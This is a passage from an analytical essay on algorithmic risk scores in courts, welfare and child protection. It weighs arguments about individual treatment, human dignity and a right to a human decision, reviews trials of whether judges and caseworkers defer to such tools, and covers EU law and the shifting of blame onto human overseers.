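They see the same fault in Loomis's case because COMPAS rated him by what other offenders had done. But Wagner's score depended on results in subjects she didn't teach, whereas COMPAS used facts about Loomis and compared them with facts about others. If that counts as herding, so does much ordinary prediction.

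### Judging people by what others did

Benjamin Eidelson, as Sabera describes his view in *Beyond "Fairness"* (2025), sets two conditions for treating someone as an individual. We must see a person's past decisions as his own, and recognise that he can reflect on his inclinations and choose differently in future. A judge sentencing a man for his second robbery could therefore give weight to the first, because he chose to commit it, but she could not treat a third robbery as inevitable. Eidelson allows statistical evidence that meets these conditions.

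Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, points out that finer tailoring doesn't solve the problem. A program with hundreds of facts about a defendant may treat him in a more personalised way than a judge who knows only ten, while still predicting his conduct from other people's. In her view, the right to individual treatment is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of criminal law. The wrongdoing of some people doesn't justify imposing extra costs on others who resemble them. She would allow a predictive factor only under three conditions:

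- **Control:** people can deliberately avoid or change it.
- **Transparency:** people know that the authorities use it, and how.
- **Burdens:** any extra cost it unavoidably imposes is outweighed by benefits to the same people who bear that cost.

Race, sex and age fail the first condition. In practice, living in a poor neighbourhood and having had little schooling fail it too. Buying a large quantity of fertiliser that could be used in a bomb might pass. Jorgensen thinks few uses of prediction in criminal law would meet all three conditions, though uncovering financial fraud looks more promising.

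A defendant's youth can count for or against him, depending on the purpose of the decision. Young offenders are more likely to offend again, so youth raises a defendant's predicted risk. But many judges also regard youth as a reason for leniency, because a nineteen-year-old is less to blame for his recklessness than a man of forty. A judge who relies on a risk score may unwittingly count a young man's age against him when she would otherwise count it in his favour.

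Sabera thinks Jorgensen concedes too much. A man who grew up in a high-crime area is likely to have friends with criminal records, so even his choice of friends isn't fully under his control. More fundamentally, nobody should receive extra punishment for crimes he may never commit. Sabera would use algorithms to look for the causes of crime, for instance to guide policies on poverty and schools.

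However, human judges generalise too. When the judge cited Loomis's history on supervision, he was presumably relying on what people with such histories tend to do. Without COMPAS, he would still have relied on a generalisation, but one that nobody had written down or tested. Human generalisations also don't seem to be much less accurate than COMPAS's. Jorgensen cites an experiment in which untrained people predicted reoffending from seven facts about each defendant and were right about 68% of the time, slightly more often than COMPAS.

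A better complaint is therefore that a formula not only generalises but also can't take account of why the usual pattern doesn't apply to someone. Loomis might have missed a supervision meeting because his bus route had closed. A judge could ask about that, but COMPAS has no input for it. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) proposes asking how far a rule takes account of the individual, how uncertain it is, and how much harm it could do. Because imprisonment does far more harm than a wrong advertisement, a court should hear a defendant out before imprisoning him, while a shop needn't ask people anything before advertising to them.

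### Bearing the moral weight

All these complaints would disappear if a system were accurate, open and responsive to every relevant fact. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that something would still be missing:

1. Some decisions change the course of a person's life, and judges, doctors and other people in authority have special duties to those they decide about.
2. Respecting the person requires someone who grasps what is at stake for them, endorses the decision as their own and bears its moral weight.
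3. A machine can't do this. It has no self-consciousness, doesn't share our vulnerability and can't take responsibility.
4. So handing such a decision to a machine fails to respect the person's dignity, even if the verdict is correct.

Susienka has in mind what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which we owe people simply because they are moral agents. She accepts that some AI systems are limited agents, since they pursue goals and respond to their surroundings. Even if such a system could someday bear the weight of a decision, it would lack the obligations that citizens have to each other, so it would still be questionable whether we should give it the task.

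The argument depends mostly on the second premise, and it is unclear what "weight" means. It might mean a feeling. Susienka writes that a life-changing decision about someone "ought not leave us cold". But suppose two judges each sentence a man after listening carefully, and give the same reasons, and afterwards one lies awake while the other sleeps well. It would be odd to say that only the judge who slept well had wronged the man. The premise is more plausible if bearing the weight means understanding the case, standing behind the decision and answering for it.

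Even so, many human decisions would fail this test. A judge who spends three minutes on each case and reads out the standard sentence hardly grasps what is at stake for each defendant. So a human decision doesn't guarantee respect, though this doesn't refute Susienka.

She also goes too far when she says that probability "tells us nothing about any individual case". A patient who learns that 95% of people survive an operation knows something useful about her own prospects, but she still doesn't know whether the doctor has considered how her case might be different.

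Susienka makes a parallel claim about the person who hands over the decision. Judges who have to apply the law to a particular defendant have reason to ask whether it is just, and citizens who take responsibility for their society develop their own capacities by doing so. If AI made these decisions for them, they would lose some of that agency, which in her view would also degrade their dignity. She warns that even a human who can overrule the machine may rarely do so. Her claim is partly a prediction that these capacities will erode, and the studies of AI's effect on skills have not tested judges.

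In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons (2026) argue that technology can't reduce the worth that everyone has as a human being, although people can fail to honour it. They think AI mainly threatens the social dignity of a judge's office, which depends partly on judges giving reasons for their decisions. A judge who couldn't explain her verdicts would have less claim to the public's respect. Social dignity can rise and fall, and it isn't always bad when an office loses some of it.

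### A right to a human decision

Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some grave cases, and that the public should decide which ones. She treats this as a moral right that does not depend on data-protection law.

Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, explains what a human judge can offer even when a machine would reach the same verdict. He starts from Plato's contrast between two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor prescribes without listening or explaining. The free doctor talks to his patients, learns from them and persuades them before he treats them. Tasioulas finds three values in a court that works like the free doctor:

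- **Explainability:** the judge's reasons justify the verdict, and they are also what led her to it.
- **Answerability:** she has committed herself to this decision and can be called to account for it.
- **Reciprocity:** she and the defendant can both understand the law and guide their conduct by it, and she responds to his arguments.

It matters what actually produced a verdict, because a persuasive explanation can give the wrong reasons. One image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the photograph. Someone could have written an excellent explanation of its answers in terms of ears and muzzles, but it would have been false. Similarly, a language model can write a persuasive judgment, but its readers may not know whether the reasons in it influenced the result.

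The people who design and deploy a program can also answer for it, but Tasioulas distinguishes their general responsibility for the system from a judge's responsibility for one decision about one person. The psychologist Mandeep Dhami reports that the offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge, even though they know a human might make more mistakes. Dhami prefers the algorithm. Tasioulas thinks the offenders have noticed something of value, though he accepts that greater accuracy might sometimes outweigh it.

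Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, is more sceptical, although Susienka cites him as an advocate of the right. Huq concludes that none of the grounds he considers justifies a general right to a human decision, whether accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for individual consideration, or side effects on society. He proposes instead a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision", which must also take account of fair procedure, privacy and equality.

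In the ordinary statistical sense, calibration means scores match what happens, so about 60% of people with a score of 60% reoffend. The following invented figures show why calibration isn't enough for fairness.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People scored | 100 | 100 |
| High risk (60% reoffend) | 50 | 20 |
| Low risk (20% reoffend) | 50 | 80 |
| People who don't reoffend | 60 | 72 |
| Of these, wrongly rated high risk | 20 (33%) | 8 (11%) |

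A high score means the same in both groups, but someone in group A who will not reoffend is three times as likely to receive one. Jorgensen reports a similar gap for COMPAS. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated about 40% of the black defendants and 25% of the white defendants as high risk. Her burdens condition forbids such a gap unless the people who bear the extra burden gain even more. Calibration alone would not address the gap, so Huq's right would need its equality requirement to do so.

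Huq's disagreement with Susienka and Tasioulas is narrower than it seems. He would keep machines out of decisions that require moral judgement and areas where there is nothing suitable to predict, but he allows them to make predictions for bail and sentencing. A machine could therefore predict how likely Loomis is to offend again, but even Huq would not let it decide how many years Loomis deserves, because that is a moral judgement.

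### Biased and tired judges

Human judges often fall far short of Tasioulas's ideal. He describes a study, cited by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, of American asylum applications assigned to judges at random. One judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. No one's safety should depend on which judge she happens to get, and a program that treated identical applications identically would remove that element of chance.

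A more accurate decision might also show more respect. Suppose a program decided 95% of asylum claims correctly and judges only 80%. If officials insisted on judges, 150 more applicants in every thousand would receive the wrong answer. Someone sent back to the country where she was tortured might reasonably think the officials had cared more about the ceremony of a human decision than about her. Susienka imagines verdicts of equal quality, but an official may have to choose between a better verdict and a human one.

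Her own position allows for this reply. She accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option overall, and that someone with long experience of biased courts may prefer it. The wrong she describes isn't obviously a case of using someone merely as a means, so even a Kantian who thinks the rule against doing so is absolute could weigh this wrong against other considerations.

It is hard to know when a machine is more accurate than a person, since a program can be consistent and still be wrong. There is no record of correct asylum decisions to check a program against, because officials rarely learn what happened to the people they sent back. Reoffending is easier to check, but researchers usually count arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too heavily on what can be quantified and neglect the rest. It may therefore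 be hardest to show that the machine is better when the decision is gravest.

Where the results are easy to check, refusing a better machine is harder to defend. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes after pressure from residents, and went back to human decisions that found far fewer. But that program assessed pipes, which are not owed a hearing as a person is. Huq also describes Catherine Taylor in Arkansas, who was refused federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. "One conscientious human being" discovered the mistake. Huq's general answer to such failures, according to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, is to aim for better machines instead of replacing them with people. Better machines could prevent future mistakes, but Taylor still needed someone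 to listen to her about the mistake in her case.

### Does dignity add anything to autonomy?

The bioethicist Ruth Macklin would say that these arguments don't need the word "dignity". In *Dignity is a useless concept*, a 2003 editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, she argued that appeals to dignity in medical ethics mean no more than respect for persons or for their autonomy.

Much of the debate about AI supports Macklin. Rubel and colleagues argue almost entirely in terms of autonomy and respect for persons. Ulgen's *AI and the Crisis of the Self* puts human dignity at the centre of AI policy and divides it into two parts: people's status as agents with autonomy and rational capacity, and treatment that doesn't diminish those capacities. Macklin could remove the word "dignity" from this account without losing anything that guides action.

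Susienka's argument is a better test. If a machine the defendant didn't choose gives him a correct verdict, a full explanation and a chance to object, the process meets most of the usual demands of autonomy. Susienka would say that he still lacks recognition from someone who takes responsibility for what happens to him. Macklin could reply that this is respect for persons under another name. She would probably be right, but the defendant would still have a complaint that autonomy alone doesn't capture.

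It would be wrong for a nursing home to let software decide everything about a man with advanced dementia without anyone considering who he is, even though he can't weigh reasons about his care. Respect for his present autonomy hardly explains this, but respect for persons might. The example therefore counts more against reducing dignity to autonomy than against Macklin's full claim, which also includes respect for persons.

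### The object formula

In German constitutional law, dignity has a role that autonomy does not. The Basic Law of 1949 opens by declaring human dignity inviolable. In the 1950s the jurist Günter Dürig drew on Kant to explain that degrading a person to an object, a mere means or an interchangeable quantity violates dignity. The Federal Constitutional Court adopted this principle, which lawyers call the object formula.

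In 1969 the court said that the state may not forcibly register and catalogue a person's whole personality, even for anonymous statistics, because this would treat the person like a thing. But it upheld the survey in dispute. In 1977 it held that a prisoner serving a life sentence must keep a real chance of regaining his freedom, since the state may not make him a mere object of its fight against crime. In 2006 it struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board.

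The formula gives a partial answer to Macklin. German law lets the state restrict people's freedom for a good enough reason, but no reason can justify a violation of dignity. Even if dignity protected the same capacities as autonomy, it would protect them more strictly. Because the protection is so strict, courts have to interpret dignity narrowly, or the state could hardly act at all. In 1970 the constitutional court conceded that the formula only points in a direction, because people often have to submit to the law whatever their own interests.

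Loomis would probably lose under this formula too, because he had a lawyer and a hearing, and the judge considered his conduct as well as his score. If a program sentenced a defendant and nobody heard him, he would have a much stronger case. So might a claimant if a benefits office turned her away because of a score that nobody would discuss with her, even though the office wouldn't have used her for anything.

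## Human oversight when the overseer defers

An institution can try to satisfy such a claimant by having an official make the final decision, with the software only advising. The official can then hear her, weigh her case and answer for the result. Wisconsin's supreme court relied on this arrangement in Loomis's case. But an official who approves whatever the software recommends does little more for the claimant than sign the decision.

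To learn whether officials judge for themselves, researchers have to find out what they decide when they can't see the software's recommendation. Counting how often officials agree with the software isn't enough, because a judge who agrees with it in three cases out of four may be deferring to it or may be reaching the same decisions on her own.

### Judges with and without a risk score

The best evidence comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. Soon after an arrest, a judicial officer there decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return (a signature bond) or to require a cash deposit. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses the person's age and criminal record to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang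 and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in which clerks calculated the scores for every case but showed them to the judicial officer only if the case number was even.

In preliminary data on 1,891 people, the judge gave signature bonds to 74.8% of those whose scores she could not see and 74.4% of those whose scores she could. Individual decisions can change even when the average does not, so *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares each decision with the tool's recommendation.

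| | Recommendation hidden | Recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and tool agreed | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash, judge chose a signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash | 9.4% | 7.4% |

The judge agreed with the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its advice, so most of the agreement did not come from deference. Showing her the recommendation reduced disagreements by a little under a fifth. Even when she could see that the tool recommended cash bail, she chose a signature bond 48% of the time.

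The judge's decisions were no more accurate with the Public Safety Assessment than without it. The tool would have done worse on its own, mainly because it recommended cash bail for more people who would have stayed out of trouble if released. So the judge had good reason not to follow it automatically.

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the full trial, which ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Decisions moved modestly towards the tool's recommendations. Among people who scored five out of six for the risk of new crime, 45% received signature bonds when the officer saw the score and 58% when the officer didn't. Yet about the same share of people went on to new criminal activity with the PSA (28%) as without it (27%). Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities didn't detectably change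 either.

Griffin and colleagues suggest that the PSA was poor at telling risky people from safe ones, and that cash bail did little. They estimate that bail would deter only about 5% of the people arrested, and that the other 95% would behave the same way with or without it.

As this second explanation suggests, a judge needs to know whether bail would make a difference, but a risk score estimates only what a person will do if released without it. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) separates people into four groups: those whom bail would deter, those who would offend either way, those who would offend in neither case, and those who would offend only if bail were imposed. Someone with a high score could belong to either of the first two groups. A judge who imposes bail just because the score is high has therefore not considered whether bail would help, even if the score is accurate.

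The same paper describes a second trial, in Utah, where judges decide from written files without a hearing. When the PSA recommended release without bail, judges who could see the recommendation still imposed cash bail in about 72% of cases, compared with 80% when it was hidden. They often overrode the tool even though working only from paperwork might seem to make deference especially likely. Utah's judges were harsher than the tool, while Dane County's were more lenient. Frequent overriding shows that judges aren't simply deferring, but it doesn't show that their own decisions are good.

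### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added a risk score to its sentencing guidelines for nonviolent felonies, hoping to keep low-risk offenders out of jail and prison. Defendants who scored just below a cutoff received a recommendation for an alternative punishment, while otherwise similar defendants just above it did not. Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* that defendants just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up and had sentences about 23% shorter.

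The recommendation clearly influenced judges, but they diverted fewer than half of the people it covered and seemed to use the scores less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

Judges departed from the tool most consistently for young defendants, whom they often treated leniently despite high scores. If they had followed every recommendation, defendants under 23 would have become 15 percentage points more likely to be locked up, relative to older defendants. The actual increase was 4 points, probably because judges traditionally treat young people more leniently, which the score wasn't designed to take into account.

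Judges also used this discretion to be lenient more often towards white defendants with high scores than towards black defendants with the same scores. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had most influence. Keeping a person in charge therefore protects defendants from some of the tool's faults but also exposes them to that person's faults.

### How general is the pattern?

*Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), finds that judges often override risk tools, that the tools have had modest effects at most, and that the evidence so far doesn't suggest over-reliance. The review gives 70% as the rate at which the Wisconsin judge followed recommendations she had seen, but the correct figure is 75.5%. Her decisions matched 70% of the recommendations that were hidden from her. Correcting the error would hardly change the review's conclusion.

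The review describes a study of 62 judges by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in which a minority made better bail decisions than an algorithm. These judges seemed to use relevant details that the algorithm lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Weaker judges were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

The review isn't based on an exhaustive search of the literature, and most of its evidence comes from the United States, where the tools are usually simple formulas. Judges there are also unusually independent. Officers of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, who decide whether to detain migrants, almost never overrode their agency's tool when it recommended detention. They work for the agency that runs the tool, and perhaps feel less free than judges to disagree with it.

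The trials could also miss a slow change in how judges think. In Dane County the same judge saw the scores in some cases and not in others. If she gradually came to weigh cases as the tool does, her decisions would shift in both groups, and comparing them would not reveal the change. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance addressed such changes. Imai and his co-authors looked for this spillover in Dane County and found none, but acknowledged that their test may have been too weak to detect it.

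### Why judges differ from people in the laboratory

People answering film questions and reasoning puzzles accepted wrong AI answers far more readily than judges followed the PSA, partly because the tasks differ. Someone who doesn't know what car a film character drives has nothing to check the AI's answer against, whereas a judge has a police affidavit, a criminal record and years of habit. Even laboratory participants resist advice about crime. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, people predicting whether defendants would reoffend changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's.

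The court studies also differ from the laboratory experiments in that they measure how far judges follow a tool that works as designed, rather than whether people notice that a particular piece of advice is wrong. An official who overrides a tool every day could still miss its worst mistakes.

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed researchers to test this on real cases. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave each report a score from 1 to 20 and flagged the riskiest as "mandatory", so a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. The fault made some scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated them and examined what workers had done with 11,802 reports from before and after the tool arrived.

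Workers investigated 66% of the reports flagged as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool flagged by mistake. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports showing a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others. So the workers had probably noticed real danger that the scores did not reflect.

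They did less well with false alarms. Most families the tool wrongly flagged still faced an investigation, and nobody knows how many would have faced one without the flag.

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the workers could still see the original records, so a faulty score didn't corrupt all their information. They had also learned to screen reports before the tool existed. If newer workers never acquire that skill, the oversight that worked in Allegheny could weaken as experienced staff retire, even if the software and the rules stay the same.

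### Better outcomes from a tool and a person

Giving officials a score has improved results in child protection, unlike in bail. *Better Together?*, by Grimon and Mills, reports a randomised trial with 4,681 participants in which giving workers access to an algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, by Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster placements and services for the children at highest risk, changed little for the others, and received fewer later reports of maltreatment.

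Perhaps scores helped here because services and placements can protect a child, whereas bail changed few people's behaviour. The trials don't show how the officials used the scores. Some may have followed a high score without further thought, while others may have taken it as a reason to reread the file. The difference may not matter much for the children, but if the county takes a child away, it matters to the parent whether anyone considered that family's circumstances.

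Tools don't always have such large effects. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a county in the western United States where workers could see scores in morning meetings but, because of a technical limitation, not in afternoon ones. Across about 130,000 observations, access to the scores led to slightly fewer investigations of low-risk families, and the effect faded over time.

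### Following the advice that fits

Officials may also follow a tool selectively. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first two, members of the public were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. In the second, however, they were more inclined to follow advice that fitted group stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert.

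The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent scandal had made Dutch officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but civil servants might also have been less prone to the bias before the scandal, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

Selective following is worrying because it looks like independent judgement. An official who accepts a tool's warnings about immigrant families but questions its warnings about families like her own will override the tool often enough to seem independent. To see that she was adding her own prejudice to the tool's, her supervisors would have to compare the warnings she rejects with those she accepts, as Stevenson and Doleac did with Virginia's judges.

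### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

For years the Dutch tax authority, which pays childcare benefits, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. It often responded to a small mistake, such as a missing signature, by demanding back everything they had received, and it drove many of them into debt. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

From 2013 the authority used a risk model to choose which applications officials should check by hand. The model treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, these officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

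An official in this position starts with a suspicion but doesn't know the reason for it. If the model flagged a mother's application because of her nationality, nothing in her receipts could clear her, and the official can't object to the reason because he never sees it. He can search her file for mistakes until he finds one. Since the authority treated small mistakes as grounds for reclaiming the full amount, checking carefully could make things worse for her.

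Allegheny's workers didn't receive reasons for the scores either. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that a list of reasons might have discouraged the workers from looking at the original records. But those workers were deciding whether a child seemed to be in danger, which they could assess without the score, and the county expected them to disagree with it sometimes. The Dutch officials worked under a policy that presumed fraud and left them little room to respond proportionately. The model was only one cause of the affair, alongside harsh legislation, the authority's own practices, and courts that upheld its demands for years. Even a reviewer who understood the model perfectly would have had to apply the same policy and legislation.

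### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the European Union since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene.

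An institution could try to evade a rule about "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve" on every case. European data-protection authorities have advised that such token review doesn't count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and SCHUFA said it had only supplied information and the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have nobody to hold to account, because the bank could say it didn't know how the score was calculated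 and the agency could say it hadn't made the decision.

Under the ruling, how much people defer to a score is a legal question, so courts may need evidence of the kind the bail trials provide. A bank whose decisions match a credit score 75% of the time isn't necessarily drawing strongly on it, since its staff might match it 70% of the time without seeing it. But if the bank refuses nearly everyone below a threshold, including people its loan officers would otherwise have approved, the score determines those decisions even if an employee signs the letter. In February 2025 the court added that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles applied to their data, and that giving them a complex formula isn't enough.

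Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act requires the makers of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in courts, credit scoring and public benefits, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of their own automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

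Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming a psychological bias, and it is right that over-reliance is a danger. But being aware of the bias is weak protection. Flawed advice misled even the specially trained doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial. Article 14 itself doesn't specify how many of a system's errors its overseers must catch.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The Commission also proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. In the meantime, a claimant who suspects that nobody really considered her case has to rely mainly on the GDPR.

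### Do oversight rules make bad tools respectable?

The legal scholar Ben Green thinks that rules of this kind can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued as follows:

1. The policies assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Research suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably.
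3. So the policies don't provide the protection they promise.
4. The promise nonetheless makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed or controversial algorithms, and shifts responsibility onto the staff who oversee them.

The second step is too strong if it means that overseers always defer. Allegheny's workers caught many wrong scores, and judges often reject recommendations. But human oversight is supposed to make decisions better or fairer, and disagreeing with a recommendation doesn't guarantee that. Virginia's judges, for example, used their discretion partly to favour white defendants. Green's conclusion therefore holds wherever an institution hasn't checked whether its overseers make decisions better or fairer.

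He would therefore require an institution, before it uses an algorithm, to justify using one for that decision at all and to produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public or its representatives should then be able to review the case. Dane County came close to doing this when it agreed to randomise the PSA from the start. The trial found neither the hoped-for benefits nor any measurable harm. Without the trial, officials could have claimed that the system was safe because a human was in charge, and nobody would have known whether they were right.

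### Hiding a choice behind a score

Green's fourth step is partly about responsibility. Rubel and colleagues use the term "agency laundering" for distancing oneself from a morally suspect action by attributing the decision to an algorithm. Like money laundering, this hides where something came from.

Suppose a council wants to spend less on home care. It buys an assessment system, chooses a threshold that will cut the hours of one client in five, and tells a disabled man that "the system" has assessed him as needing nine hours a week. The system calculated the nine hours, but the council decided how much to save and whom the threshold would affect. He can't challenge those decisions if he doesn't know that anyone made them, and the council has kept that information from him.

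Putting a caseworker in charge of the final decision may make it easier for a council to deflect complaints. If someone complains that the software is unfair, the council can reply that a trained professional made the decision. If he complains about the caseworker, it can reply that she followed an objective assessment. The applicant in the SCHUFA case faced much the same problem, because the agency and the bank could each refer his complaint to the other.

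Judges can use a score to deflect blame for good decisions as well as bad ones. In Virginia, the risk score for sex offenders could only justify longer sentences, yet sentences fell overall after courts adopted it. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected judges who wanted to be lenient. Many judges told them that releasing someone who reoffends is worse for a judge than locking up someone who wouldn't have. If a low score lets a judge give a fair sentence that she would otherwise be afraid to give, the defendant benefits, but the judge still owes the public her real reasons. If she had already decided to be lenient and says that the score required it, she is concealing her own judgement, even though it was a good one.

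### The supervisor who takes the blame

Blame can also shift from the institution to the person who oversees the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little real control can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

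In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors charged her but not the company, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment. She was far from blameless, but the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and not guarding against complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each car from two to one. People predictably fail at watching a machine that nearly always works, and Uber had made that failure more likely.

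Employers who use supervisors to catch errors are not usually treating them merely as means, because the supervisors know the job and can share its purpose. The case is different if a supervisor defers to the AI and her employer keeps her mainly to have somebody to blame.

Suppose a woman reviews automated refusals of disability benefit. She has to get through 200 in an eight-hour day, which gives her less than two and a half minutes for each. Her managers tell her that she is the safeguard against mistakes. They know that she can't read the files in that time, but they keep the post so that they have an official to blame if a refusal turns out to be a disaster. She can't consent to being their scapegoat, because she doesn't know about the plan, and she could hardly share its aim without giving up her interest in keeping her job and good name. On Kerstein's test, they use her merely as a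 means, much as Kant's borrower uses the lender.

If her managers told her the truth and she took the job anyway because it paid well, they would no longer be deceiving her, though they might still be exploiting her if she had no better option. The arrangement would still deceive the claimants, who think that somebody has considered their cases. Her consent can't excuse that, because the claimants are the ones owed the consideration.

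Most managers are probably in neither position. They believe that a human reviewer helps but have never checked. They don't expect a scandal, so they aren't using the reviewer as a scapegoat, but they treat her carelessly if one happens and they let her take the blame. But once a manager has seen figures showing that reviewers approve 199 out of 200 refusals, or that they let through errors planted to test them, he can't reasonably still believe that they are a safeguard. If he keeps them in place without giving them more time, better information or real authority to disagree, he is choosing the appearance of oversight, and he should answer for the errors that get through.
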